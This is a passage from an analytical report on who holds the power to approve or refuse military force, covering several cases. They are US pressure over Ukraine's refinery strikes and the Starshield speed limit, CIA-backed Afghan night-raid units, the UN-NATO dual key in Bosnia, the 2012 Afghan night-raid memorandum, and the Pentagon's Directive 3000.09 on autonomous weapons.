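So American officials threatened to withhold other support. At talks in Miami on 9 October, Trump's advisers Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner warned that Ukraine could lose American intelligence, which it also uses to defend itself against missiles. Report's *FT* (2026) recounts that a senior Ukrainian official told the Financial Times the strikes would continue. Kyiv Independent's *US threatens to cut intel sharing, arms shipments to Ukraine* reports Ukrainian officials as saying that the Americans also threatened to cut arms shipments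 under PURL, a scheme through which governments, mainly European, bought Ukraine $6.7 billion of American weapons in its first year.

The threats may have had some effect. After Trump announced an energy ceasefire on 11 October, Zelensky said Ukraine would respect one if Russia did, and pointed out that no Russian refineries had burned the previous night. He could have been responding to American pressure, or making an offer that would embarrass Moscow if it refused. The restraint had ended by mid-November, when Ukraine's General Staff said a refinery at Nizhnekamsk, in Russia's Tatarstan region, had been hit.

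Ukrainian forces control drones through Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. During the same dispute, the system suddenly began to disconnect any terminal moving faster than 160 kilometres per hour. Interceptor drones flying below this limit could not catch Russia's jet-powered drones, some of which exceed 400 kilometres per hour, according to Mediafax's *Ucraina negociază cu SUA eliminarea restricțiilor Starshield*.

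Ukraine had no good replacement. It already used OneWeb, a European satellite network, but OneWeb could not yet handle communications for fast military drones. An aircraft version of Starshield had no speed limit, but it cost much more and came from the same supplier.

But the limit hardly touched the strikes that Washington was complaining about. Starlink's use over Russia was already restricted, and the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point had designed its weapons to reach their targets without it. Its chief executive, Iryna Terekh, estimated that this solution gave the company only 15 to 20 percent of what it could do if Starlink worked over Russia, according to UA.News' *Fire Point Has Learned to Operate Without Starlink During Attacks on Russia*. The new limit mainly hurt interceptors and the medium-range drones that attack Russian forces in occupied Ukraine. If someone imposed it because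 of the refineries, it punished Ukraine but did little to block the strikes.

It isn't clear that anyone did impose it for that reason, because the people who might have made the decision blamed one another or denied that there had been one:

- Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House. A senior American official answered that the president had never made such a request. Both claims are in The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*.
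- Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that the government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limits were up to the military or the president.
- Hegseth said that the government had restricted nothing and that the company could make such decisions itself under its terms of service, according to UA.News' *Hegset denied U.S. involvement in the restrictions on Starlink in Ukraine*.
- People familiar with the matter told CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* that Musk had made the decision.

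These accounts can't all be right, and most of the sources for the detailed ones are unnamed. Under the Pentagon's review, Ukraine at least had someone to ask, but with Starshield, Ukrainian officials spent two days calling the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon to find out who had refused them.

*Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions* (Hallas, 2026) reported on 24 October that the systems were working again. But *Zelenskyy Says Starshield Restrictions Threaten Ukraine’s Energy Defenses Ahead of Winter* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that by 15 November interceptors were still losing contact above the same speed along the front line and over occupied territory. Later that month, two Ukrainian military sources said in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Kyiv Independent) that the limits had caused heavy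 drone losses and forced the military to cancel some missions.

Those cancelled missions are hard to reconcile with stated American policy. *U.S. urges Ukraine backers to prioritize front-line gear* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on 17 November Colby told Ukraine's backers that deep strikes into Russia had not worked and that they should instead support front-line fighting and "midrange strikes". The speed limit was disrupting midrange strikes. Either the Pentagon didn't control the limit, or it was willing to obstruct the strikes it recommended. Colby declined to comment on the restrictions.

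On 2 December Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that American intelligence and the weapons Ukraine had paid for were still arriving, but that the Starlink speed limit remained (UA.News, *Sybiga Announced Speed Limits for Starlink in Ukraine*). Washington had apparently not carried out its most serious threats, even though the refinery strikes had continued. Cutting off warnings of incoming missiles would have exposed Ukrainian cities and angered the allies who were buying American weapons, so Ukraine had some reason to doubt that Washington would do it.

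### Afghan strike units and the CIA

In Afghanistan, the CIA supported several Afghan strike forces that raided homes at night in search of insurgents. They included the Khost Protection Force, in the east, and four regional forces numbered 01 to 04, known as the Zero Units. On paper, they came under the National Directorate of Security, Afghanistan's intelligence service.

Human Rights Watch reported in *They've Shot Many Like This* (2019) that these forces operated outside the ordinary Afghan and American military chains of command. The CIA had largely recruited, trained, equipped and overseen them. Human Rights Watch documented 14 cases of serious abuse between late 2017 and mid-2019, including raids in which the forces shot civilians.

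For ProPublica's *The Night Raids* (2022), the journalist Lynzy Billing investigated the 02 unit, which operated around the eastern city of Jalalabad. She counted at least 452 civilians killed in 107 raids over four years. American special operations soldiers often went on the raids, and the unit relied on American intelligence and air support. Her count includes only the raids she could trace, so it can't show what share of all raids killed civilians.

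The formal Afghan chain of command had little control over the 02 unit. After the unit killed four brothers in Jalalabad in September 2019, President Ashraf Ghani accepted the resignation of Masoom Stanekzai, the head of the intelligence service, but the unit kept operating. Ghani could remove the official formally responsible for the unit, but his government did not supply most of the unit's resources. A 2012 agreement to give Afghan officials a say over night raids had not changed who supplied them.

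Withdrawing some of the CIA's inputs would have stopped a raid faster than withdrawing others. Without helicopters, a unit could not have reached a distant village that night, though it could still have driven to a nearby one. Faulty or missing American intelligence would have left it with tips from local informants, who sometimes had grudges. Stopping the pay might have broken up a unit within months but would not have stopped a raid planned for that evening. To stop a raid at the last minute, an American officer would have needed control of the aircraft or a commander who wanted to keep his American support.

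There is much less evidence about whether the CIA used this power. It told Human Rights Watch that it would not knowingly take part in illegal activities and that many of the allegations were probably false or exaggerated. It told ProPublica that the United States took extraordinary measures to reduce civilian casualties and treated claims of abuse with the utmost seriousness. The CIA gave neither organization an example of a raid it had stopped or a unit it had stopped paying, though it may have done either in secret. Still, if the reports of repeated abuses are even roughly right, the CIA either did not know what the units were doing or knew and kept supporting them.

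### Substitutes for what the approver controls

The table sets out what the approver controlled in each case and whether the requester could have managed without it.

| Action | What the approver controlled | Substitute | Known use of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied aircraft with American bombs, around 1960 | An armed guard | None needed if a pilot got past him | None |
| The same bombs with coded locks | The code | Rebuilding the bomb, given time | None |
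| HIMARS strikes | Verified coordinates | Ukraine's own, at the cost of more wasted rockets | Long-range coordinates withheld in early 2025 |
| ATACMS and Storm Shadow strikes into Russia | Targeting data and, for ATACMS, new missiles | Ukrainian drones, for some targets | At least one request refused in 2025 |
| Ukrainian drone strikes on refineries | Some intelligence, but not the drones | Ukrainian navigation and other intelligence | Threats, which did not stop the strikes |
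| Afghan night raids | Pay, aircraft and intelligence | Local vehicles and informants, for nearby raids | No public record |

An empty entry in the last column can mean different things. The nuclear lock code worked without anyone having to refuse, because an ally who knew he couldn't detonate the bomb had no reason to steal it. The lack of any known refusal in Afghanistan is more troubling, because the reported abuses continued while the CIA kept supplying the units.

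Refusing can also weaken a supplier's power to stop an action, because a requester who loses something with each refusal has a reason to invest in a substitute. Suppose that refusals deprive Ukraine of strikes worth two destroyed depots a month, and that building a missile to replace the American one would cost as much as destroying 24 depots is worth. The missile is worth building if Ukraine expects the refusals to continue for more than a year. A supplier who refuses rarely, and only for predictable reasons, gives the requester less reason to build it. Terekh asked for an alliance in which "the rules are known in advance", and her company has meanwhile developed its own ballistic missile with a range of about 300 kilometres.

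Nuclear weapons are much harder to replace than coordinates, but an ally with enough money and determination could build its own. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, months before Holifield's tour, and went on to build a nuclear force it could use without an American code.

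## What the approver gains or loses by refusing: Bosnia and Afghan night raids

An approver who controls something the requester can't replace can enforce a refusal, but she must be willing to refuse. Either answer can have bad consequences for her that have little to do with the merits of the request. Her own people may face retaliation if she consents, and she may anger an ally or be blamed for what happens next if she refuses.

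Suppose she knows that a strike would do good worth *G*. Consenting would cost her *K*, and refusing would cost her *C*. Consenting is then worth *G* − *K* and refusing is worth −*C*, so she consents if

*G* + *C* > *K*.

Unlike the approver in the earlier acceptance threshold, she has no doubts about the request, but she may still refuse a good one. In an invented example, a strike is worth 10 and she loses 3 by refusing it. If she approves, there is a 40 percent chance that the enemy will respond by seizing her troops, a loss of 40. Her expected loss from that response, *K*, is 16, which is more than 10 + 3, so she refuses. If she first moves most of the troops out of reach and the chance falls to 10 percent, *K* is 4 and she consents. She also consents if the troops stay where they are but she would lose 8 by refusing. With both changes, she approves even a strike that does slightly more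 harm than good, such as one worth −2, because −2 + 8 is more than 4.

### Two keys over Bosnia

In the Bosnian war of the early 1990s, Bosnian Serb forces besieged towns held by the country's mainly Muslim government. A UN peacekeeping force, UNPROFOR, brought in aid, often along roads that the Serbs controlled. In the spring of 1993 the UN Security Council declared Srebrenica, Sarajevo, Gorazde and three other towns "safe areas". Boulden recounts in *NATO and the United Nations During UNPROFOR* that the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, thought full protection would take 34,000 more troops. The Council chose a "light option" of 7,600, who took a year to arrive, and relied on the threat of air attack for the rest of the protection.

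NATO had the aircraft, but its members disagreed about using them. The United States, which had no troops on the ground in Bosnia, wanted air strikes. Members with peacekeepers there feared that the Serbs would retaliate against their soldiers. In August 1993 the alliance agreed to prepare strikes but to require UN approval before carrying them out. According to Boulden, this condition gave the troop-contributing countries some protection for their soldiers.

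Jenonne Walker, an American official at the time, remembered the condition as a British addition that Washington had never accepted. In *International Decision Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015), the transcript of a conference in The Hague, she describes listening to the meeting on an open line and shouting "No, no, no!" at the American ambassador. But the editors' notes cite a newspaper report, from the day before the meeting, that American officials were already prepared to let Boutros-Ghali approve the first attack.

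The United Nations described the resulting dual key in a 1999 report on its own conduct in Bosnia. Boutros-Ghali had to authorise the first use of air power. After that, the UN force commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe both had to agree to an air strike, and each needed authority from his own organisation.

UN officials also insisted on a distinction between two kinds of attack. Close air support protected peacekeepers who were under attack at that moment. Air strikes were offensive and could hit targets far from any fighting, in order to force the Serbs to do something such as lift a siege. A request for close air support typically went through these steps:

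1. A UN battalion under fire asked its sector headquarters for aircraft.
2. The sector headquarters passed the request to the UN commander for Bosnia, in Sarajevo.
3. Sarajevo passed it to Zagreb, in Croatia, where the force commander for the whole region and Boutros-Ghali's special representative, Yasushi Akashi, had their headquarters.
4. If the UN consented, NATO's commander decided whether to send the aircraft.

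In 1994, Boutros-Ghali delegated authority over close air support to Akashi but formally kept authority over air strikes for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rift Opens Over Bosnia Air Strikes*. In practice, Akashi also gave the UN's answer on several air strikes.

The procedure failed its first test on 12 March 1994. A Serb tank was shelling Bihac, one of the safe areas, and some rounds landed near French peacekeepers. Their commander asked for close air support, but approval took so long that no aircraft attacked.

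### Akashi's refusal at Gorazde

The threat of bombing had worked a month earlier. After a mortar round killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market, NATO gave both sides ten days to withdraw their heavy weapons from around the city or put them under UN control. The Serbs had moved most of their weapons by the deadline. Boulden gives some of the credit to Russia, which sent peacekeepers to Sarajevo shortly before the deadline. Several hundred UN soldiers moved into Serb-held territory to watch the weapons that stayed, and some observers warned that these soldiers could become hostages.

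Serb forces attacked Gorazde at the end of March. NATO aircraft bombed them in close air support on 10 and 11 April, and the shelling stopped both times. On 14 April the Serbs seized about 150 UN personnel, most of them soldiers at the weapons collection points near Sarajevo.

Two days later a Serb missile brought down a NATO aircraft that was trying to attack tanks. NATO commanders complained that the UN had asked the pilot to fly over the target several times to confirm that the tank was attacking, which gave the Serbs more time to shoot. NATO's southern commander then used his key to protect his own people, too. He announced that he would approve no more attacks on tactical targets because of the risk to his aircraft.

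On 22 April NATO ordered the Serbs to cease fire at once and to pull back from the centre of Gorazde within about a day and a half, but they kept shelling. The next day the southern commander, Admiral Leighton Smith, asked for permission to begin air strikes before the withdrawal deadline expired. Akashi, who was negotiating with Serb leaders in Belgrade, refused because he thought they needed more time to comply. The Los Angeles Times' *Dispute Delays Air Strikes in Bosnia* reported that American officials and NATO commanders were furious.

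Akashi's power of approval was substantive by the counterfactual test. He knew what was happening, he gave a reason specific to that day, and the aircraft did not attack. He had approved close air support on 11 and 16 April, so he did not refuse every request.

It is harder to say whether Akashi was right to refuse. The Serb leaders agreed to a ceasefire that same day, and their forces advanced no further. But the agreement left them with most of the ground they had taken, about 15 percent of the presumed safe area. They had also signed under a NATO ultimatum, so Akashi's patience worked partly because NATO was ready to bomb. UN officials later concluded that the Serbs had advanced in steps, pausing each time to see whether NATO would use force. If so, a refusal that saved lives on 23 April might also have encouraged the next offensive.

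### The October 1994 understanding

That October the UN and NATO tried to improve the arrangement. NATO announced that its air strikes would be timely, that the Serbs would in principle get no tactical warning, and that each strike would normally have several authorised targets, three or four where possible. These terms made it harder for the UN to approve a strike and then weaken it by warning the Serbs or authorising only one minor target. But the dual key remained, so the UN could still refuse a strike altogether.

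The UN force could also limit the strikes it approved. In November, aircraft from Udbina, an airfield in Serb-held Croatia, were attacking Bihac. NATO wanted to put the whole airfield out of action. The UN force insisted that NATO hit only the runway and leave the aircraft alone, and NATO did so on 21 November.

When the Serbs kept advancing on Bihac, NATO and the UN could not agree on any larger attack. NATO did not want to bomb without first destroying the Serbs' air defences, but UN commanders said that an air campaign on that scale would amount to going to war with the Serbs. Destroying the missiles would have made pilots safer but peacekeepers less safe, so NATO's condition for approving an attack gave the UN a reason to refuse.

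The UN asked the governments that had supplied the peacekeepers whether they wanted to overrule the commanders. Of the 17 ambassadors who spoke, nine supported the UN force's restrictive approach and eight could not understand why it was not doing more. The ambassadors made no firm decision.

### The hostages of May 1995

In the spring of 1995, the UN commander in Bosnia, British general Rupert Smith, wanted a firmer response. After a mortar round killed 11 people in Sarajevo on 7 May, he requested air strikes, and Akashi refused. At a meeting with Boutros-Ghali five days later, Akashi argued that using more force would have serious harmful consequences. General Bernard Janvier, the force commander in Zagreb, warned that air attacks would lead to "hostages, and certain losses".

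Later that month both sides took heavy weapons out of the collection points around Sarajevo and began firing them. Smith set a deadline, which the Serbs ignored, and this time Akashi authorised strikes, at 4:20 p.m. on 25 May. Thirteen minutes later a liaison officer told him that six aircraft had hit two ammunition bunkers near Pale, the Bosnian Serb capital. The two-key system could therefore approve strikes quickly. NATO had had a day or more to prepare, but the main difference from earlier requests was that both key-holders wanted the strike.

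The Serbs retaliated by firing a shell into the town of Tuzla, killing 71 people. After a second round of strikes the next day, they took several hundred hostages. More than 400 UN personnel were soon captive or trapped in Serb-held territory, and Serb television showed some of them handcuffed to possible targets. Akashi and Janvier had predicted this danger.

On 27 May Akashi reported that he had told Smith to put the safety of UN personnel ahead of carrying out the mandate for the time being. The Serbs released the last hostages on 18 June. Newspapers reported a secret deal in which Janvier had promised no more air strikes. Janvier had met the Serb commander, General Ratko Mladic, three times that month, and Mladic had offered him an agreement that linked the hostages' release to an end to air attacks. Janvier said he refused to sign, and the UN's investigators found no evidence of a deal.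 But Mladic may not have needed one, because the hostage-taking had already changed the UN's priorities.

Rupert Smith drew a different lesson from it. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that helped publish the conference papers, he had argued that the Serbs took hostages to prevent air strikes, and that only firmer action would break the cycle of escalation and retreat. A hostage-taker who gets what he wants has a reason to take hostages again, so in the earlier formula, each refusal made out of fear for the hostages would raise *K* for the next request.

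### Five days at Srebrenica

Serb forces attacked the safe area of Srebrenica on 6 July 1995. A Dutch battalion was there to protect it, and its commander asked for close air support as Serb tanks fired on his observation posts. The table lists the requests, using the UN's report and, for the last one, the FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone*, which does not give that request's exact date.

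| Date | What happened to the request |
|---|---|
| 6 July | The sector headquarters in Tuzla approved it. The chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged it because he thought the situation did not yet justify a last resort. |
| 8 July | The chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged it again and preferred to withdraw the soldiers under attack. |
| 9 July | Sarajevo sent Zagreb a standing written request, in case Serb forces attacked a new Dutch blocking position. |
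| 10 July (apparently) | Tuzla and Sarajevo approved another request and passed it to Zagreb. The UN deferred the air support. |

On 9 July an aide told Akashi that Zagreb had not yet received a request. This was technically true, because Sarajevo had turned down the earlier ones. Staff officers there were applying Janvier's criteria, which the chief of staff considered very restrictive. A tally of Zagreb's refusals would therefore have shown none for the days when bombing a few tanks might have done the most good. Some sources told the UN's investigators that the battalion asked again on the morning of 10 July, but the investigators could not establish whether it did, because they found no written record and several key people didn't remember a request.

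Officers in Sarajevo and Zagreb refused partly because they feared retaliation and partly because they misjudged what the Serbs wanted. They apparently thought Mladic's forces were after some strategic ground in the south of the enclave, not the town, so each refusal seemed to risk little. Documents from Serb sources suggest that this was the Serbs' aim at first. Local Serb officials later said they decided to take the town only when they judged that the UN was unwilling or unable to stop them. If they were telling the truth, air support on 6 or 8 July might have saved the enclave, although the bombs at Gorazde in 1994 had stopped the shelling only briefly.

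By the evening of 9 July, the Serbs were holding 30 of the Dutch commander's soldiers, and he himself reported that close air support was no longer feasible because Serb artillery north of the town would respond with a barrage.

That night the UN warned the Serbs in writing that NATO aircraft would attack if the Serbs attacked the Dutch blocking position south of the town. The Serbs tried to go around the position. The UN's investigators thought the wording of the warning might have led the Serbs to believe they could attack Bosnian government troops freely as long as they left the peacekeepers alone. In 1993 an earlier force commander had refused to publish his criteria for air attacks because he expected the warring sides to stay just below the threshold.

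Srebrenica fell on 11 July. Serb soldiers then killed between 7,000 and 8,000 Muslim men, according to a BBC account that Macau Daily Times reprinted.

### Who held the UN's key

Later that month Boutros-Ghali and the allied governments met in London. American officials said afterwards that the allies had agreed in writing to let Rupert Smith and Admiral Leighton Smith decide on air strikes between them, which would have bypassed Boutros-Ghali, Akashi and Janvier. Boutros-Ghali's spokesman, Ahmed Fawzi, disagreed. "The secretary general holds the key," he told reporters, adding that Boutros-Ghali might delegate it. A French diplomat doubted that his government would let anyone exclude Janvier, who was French. When a Security Council member asked the British ambassador, David Hannay, about the dual key, he reportedly replied that "we will respect the established procedures", which left unclear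 what those procedures were.

The quarrel mattered because the possible key-holders would probably have given different answers. Boutros-Ghali had told the Council in May that he wanted the UN to use force only in self-defence. Akashi and Janvier had been through the hostage crisis, and they had refused strikes that Rupert Smith requested. In August the UN's key passed to the commanders on the ground, and Walker thought the arrangement worked better after that.

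On 28 August another attack hit the Sarajevo market. Rupert Smith made sure that the last British troops had left Gorazde that night before he authorised air strikes. NATO then bombed Bosnian Serb targets into September in Operation Deliberate Force. Bucknam (2003) writes in *Responsibility of Command* that the operation was important in helping the American negotiator Richard Holbrooke end the war, but that most professional officers see air power as only one of several necessary causes.

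Two commanders still had to agree, so the dual key can't explain both the refusals and the bombing. Peacekeepers had left the most exposed places, which made consenting less risky, and after Srebrenica refusing would have had serious consequences. Also, the man who held the UN's key thought bombing could work. These changes came within a few weeks of each other, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

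Bucknam points to a disagreement about the benefits of bombing as well as its risks. The UN generals were soldiers, NATO's senior commanders in the dispute were mostly airmen, and the two groups have long disagreed about what air power can do. General Michael Rose, who commanded the UN force in Bosnia in 1994, opposed air strikes that February, two months before the first hostage-taking after a NATO attack. He would probably have refused some requests even if every peacekeeper had been safe.

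### Whether the UN was right to have a veto

The UN had good reasons to want a key. The Serbs would seize its soldiers, and its aid convoys needed Serb permission to pass. Rose wrote that 2.7 million people depended on UN aid, and that "Every time I called for NATO air strikes" movement across Serb-held territory stopped and people died. Boutros-Ghali also worried that attacking one side would destroy the impartiality that the aid depended on. If NATO had held the only key, it could have bombed without weighing the harm, which fell mostly on people other than its own air crews.

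But the veto also delayed or blocked force when civilians needed it. US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015) reports that participants at the Hague conference agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response. The participants included Akashi, Rupert Smith and Joris Voorhoeve, the Dutch defence minister in 1995. Voorhoeve thought that air power could have deterred attacks on the safe areas, but that nobody had systematically threatened to use it before August 1995.

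Impartiality is the weaker of the UN's two reasons. It was a sensible policy for delivering food but hard to combine with a promise to deter attacks on six towns when the Serbs were doing most of the attacking. Boulden suggests that the policy may have been wrong for the situation, whatever NATO did.

The danger to the troops was real, but it could have been reduced. Peter Galbraith, the American ambassador to Croatia, asked at the conference why the UN had not pulled its people out of Serb territory before each bombing. David Harland, who had worked on the UN's Srebrenica report, answered that Rose had wanted them there as a sign of even-handedness and had not wanted any bombing. Shashi Tharoor, a former UN official, blamed the governments for wanting both a peacekeeping force and the appearance of muscular air power. He said the UN had repeatedly told them they couldn't have both. American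 officials had concluded in May 1995 that withdrawing the force would look like giving in to Serb blackmail. Carl Bildt, a European negotiator, pointed out that someone would still have had to drive food to the besieged towns.

On this evidence, the worst mistake was to leave lightly armed soldiers among the people NATO was threatening to bomb. Given that mistake, Akashi's caution in 1994 is defensible. The refusals at Srebrenica are much harder to defend, because the UN had told the Bosnian government's forces there that it would not return the weapons they had handed over in 1993. One senior UN officer explained that the UN, not those forces, was responsible for defending the enclave. An approver who has disarmed the people asking for help owes them more than an ordinary ally would, and a calculation that counts only the approver's own troops leaves out that obligation.

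### Afghan review of night raids

In Afghanistan the approver had more to lose by refusing. American and Afghan troops were raiding homes at night in search of insurgents. The American military considered the raids essential, but many Afghans resented them, and President Hamid Karzai repeatedly demanded an end to them, according to Associated Press (2012). In November 2011 a national assembly of elders called for Afghans to take control of night operations. On 8 April 2012 the Afghan defence minister, Abdul Rahim Wardak, and the American commander, General John Allen, signed a memorandum that was supposed to give Afghans that control.

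Clark (2012), a researcher at the Afghanistan Analysts Network, published the full text. A raid on a home was to go through these steps:

1. An Operational Coordination Group reviewed the mission and decided whether to approve it. All its members were Afghans from the security and law enforcement agencies, including the army, the police and the intelligence service.
2. An Afghan judge issued a warrant. Truthout's *US Transfers Control of Night Raids to Afghanistan* reports that the warrant could come after the raid only in limited cases, and then within 72 hours.
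3. An Afghan special operations unit carried out the raid. Only Afghans were to search the house, and American troops would join them only if "required or requested".
4. American forces supplied whatever support the unit needed, such as intelligence, helicopters, air support and medical evacuation.

DW reported that the deal gave Afghan authorities the right to halt raids before they happened. But the memorandum defines special operations as operations that the group has approved and that Afghan forces conduct. On a literal reading, a raid that the group had refused would not be a special operation, and nothing in the text expressly forbids American troops to carry it out themselves. The memorandum even provides for Afghans whom American forces detain "outside special operations".

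That reading may be too literal. A spokeswoman for the NATO-led force told Clark that the memorandum covered every special operations or counterterrorism mission likely to end in someone's detention. But she didn't know at first whether it covered air strikes, and Clark thought it was unclear whether the CIA, whose Afghan units also raided homes, would consider itself bound. Any dispute would go first to a committee led jointly by Wardak and Allen or their delegates. If the committee couldn't resolve it, the two governments could try to settle it through diplomatic consultations. The text doesn't specify whether a disputed raid could go ahead in the meantime.

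The number of refusals would help show whether the group used its authority. Accounts from that April were written too early to include a count, and the memorandum required the group to report to senior Afghan commanders but did not require it to publish its decisions. We would also need to know what happened to the refused raids, particularly whether American forces carried any out alone.

### Whether control had passed to the Afghans

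American officials presented the memorandum as both a milestone and a formality. Captain John Kirby, a Pentagon spokesman, said "Not a lot is different" (Garamone, 2012, *Memo Acknowledges Afghan Paradigm Shift, Spokesman Says*). His colleague George Little told reporters that the Afghan review was not necessarily an impediment "in any way whatsoever" (The Washington Times, 2012). The Christian Science Monitor's *Afghanistan night-raid deal* also predicted little practical change for American troops.

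These officials could reasonably have meant that approval would be quick, but a review that never delayed or stopped a raid would be nominal. Karzai also needed to show Afghans that he had won control, while the Pentagon needed to reassure Americans that the raids would continue.

The disagreement was partly about how much Afghans had controlled before. According to a Pentagon account on DVIDS, a US military news service, Afghans already planned and led the vast majority of raids. Clark cites an Associated Press estimate that Afghan forces took part in 97 percent of night raids but led only 40 percent. She found that "Afghan-led" could mean anything from Afghans ordering and conducting an operation to an Afghan being first through the door. The NATO-led force had repeatedly called a July 2011 raid that killed an Afghan journalist "Afghan-led", although only American troops had taken part.

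Clark still considered the memorandum a major gain for Afghan sovereignty. She could imagine American advisers remaining in command in practice while their Afghan colleagues deferred to them, but she thought the Afghans now had the means to take some control if they chose to. *Afghan Military to Take Over Night Raids* reports that some Afghan observers doubted their army was ready. The NATO-led International Security Assistance Force claimed only that the agreement "begins a process" (*U.S., Afghan forces sign Special Operations agreement*, 2012).

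### What a refusal would have cost Karzai

Before April 2012, Karzai could condemn raids he had no say in. Clark expected that to end, because Afghans would now hold Karzai responsible if a raid killed civilians or dishonoured a household. This gave Karzai a stronger reason to want his officials to stop the worst raids.

He also had reasons not to stop too many raids. The Afghan units needed American helicopters and intelligence, and the United States had promised to help build up the country's special forces. The two governments were still negotiating a larger agreement on the American presence in Afghanistan. The dispute over night raids had been holding that agreement up, which gave Karzai some leverage until he settled it. Once Wardak had signed, refusing individual raids probably put less pressure on the United States, and it risked losing help that the Afghan forces could not replace.

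The officers on the review group faced a different choice from Karzai's. An officer who refused a raid on a suspected bomb-maker could expect blame if a bomb went off the following week, but little credit if he had spared an innocent family, because hardly anyone would find out. Much of the intelligence on the suspect also came from the Americans, who were well placed to tell him he was wrong. He would probably approve most requests unless Karzai's government made clear that it expected some refusals and would support the officers who made them.

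In Bosnia, by contrast, the incentives mostly favored refusal. If Akashi consented, the Serbs might seize his colleagues that night, whereas the people who would suffer from a refusal lived in the safe areas and had no say in the decision. If an Afghan officer consented, he put a village family at risk, while a refusal could damage his own service. In both cases the approver had more reason to consider the people he worked with than the civilians whose lives depended on his answer.

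A refusal was also more likely to hold in Bosnia. NATO had the aircraft to bomb without the UN's consent, but France and Britain, two of its leading members, had about 3,800 and 3,200 soldiers in the UN force in March 1995, which gave them reason to respect a refusal. American commanders in Afghanistan had their own troops and helicopters, and no third government had soldiers in the Afghan review group's care, so none had that reason to stop a raid the group had refused.

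Moving peacekeepers out of Gorazde made it easier for the UN to consent. Afghan forces would have needed their own helicopters and intelligence for their officers to refuse more easily. The memorandum committed the United States to help develop "the full range of Afghan capabilities" for these operations, but in the meantime an officer who turned down an American request needed American helicopters for his own side's next raid.

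## Human approval of automated agents: rules, user behaviour and design

The Afghan review group considered raids one at a time. Under American rules for autonomous weapons, most of the approval happens much earlier, when officials decide whether to develop a weapon and whether to send it to the troops. In some cases nobody has to approve the individual attack.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

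The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The design of both kinds must let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

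The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or use the phrase "human in the loop". It requires designers to make judgement possible, and it separately requires the people who authorise or operate weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. A commander could meet both requirements by deciding where and when to switch on an approved autonomous weapon, without seeing any of the targets it then attacks. A person must select the targets for a semi-autonomous weapon, but selecting one after looking at a screen for 20 seconds would meet that requirement.

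The table compares the directive's wording with the five conditions that determined whether approval was substantive in the earlier cases.

| Condition | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Controls that trained operators readily understand, and clear feedback on the system's status | What an operator must know about the target |
| Time | Attacks that end within the period and area the commander intended | How long anyone must have to decide |
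| Coverage | Senior review of new autonomous weapons and of substantial changes to old ones | Four exempt classes, a waiver, and software that isn't a weapon |
| Enforceability | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Whether an operator can stop every attack already under way |
| Incentives | Nothing specific | What happens to someone who refuses |

Under the directive, an operator must be able to understand the weapon and switch off its functions, but may have no part in choosing the target. Only "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons must let a person intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, and the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon also includes weapons without that feature.

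The strictest approval comes before an autonomous weapon is ever used. Three senior officials must all approve the weapon before formal development, and three must all approve it again before it enters service, so any one of them can stop it. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design allows human judgement and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

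This is a blanket approval, but the directive limits it better than the South Vietnamese authorities limited their free fire zones. The approval no longer covers the weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Someone must also monitor the weapon in service for such changes. How well these limits work depends largely on who decides that a change is substantial, especially for software that its developers update every few weeks.

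Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised ones. The supervised weapons are exempt when they defend a base, ship or vehicle against incoming missiles or other equipment, and the attack needs an urgent response or comes in large numbers. This second exemption is reasonable, since a ship's crew can't weigh up 40 incoming missiles one by one. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The design rule on human judgement would still apply, but the senior officials wouldn't have checked that the weapon met it.

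The directive also excludes cyber weapons and systems that aren't weapons. Software that only recommends targets seems to fall into the second group, unless it is part of a weapon. If that reading is right, a system like Maven could supply thousands of targets without any review under the directive. The directive would then require only one person for each strike, the weapon operator who selects the target.

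Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise. It's hard to judge from outside how strict the senior review has been. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon with DefenseScoop (2023), so the public doesn't know whether the officials have ever refused to approve a weapon.

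The US Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons may have deterred some projects before anyone applied for approval. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes an Army colonel developing counter-drone technology who believed the policy forbade him to use autonomy in ways that it in fact exempted from senior review.

### The update ordered in June 2026

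On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and required a review every year after that. No reissued text has turned up. Vincent's (2026) article of 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the Pentagon's plans for a new drone headquarters without mentioning the directive. That is only weak evidence that the update is late, because the article was about a different document and the Pentagon doesn't publicise every policy change.

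Senator Ruben Gallego was worried about a hurried revision. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any change that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions, while people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. These definitions determine which weapons need the senior review.

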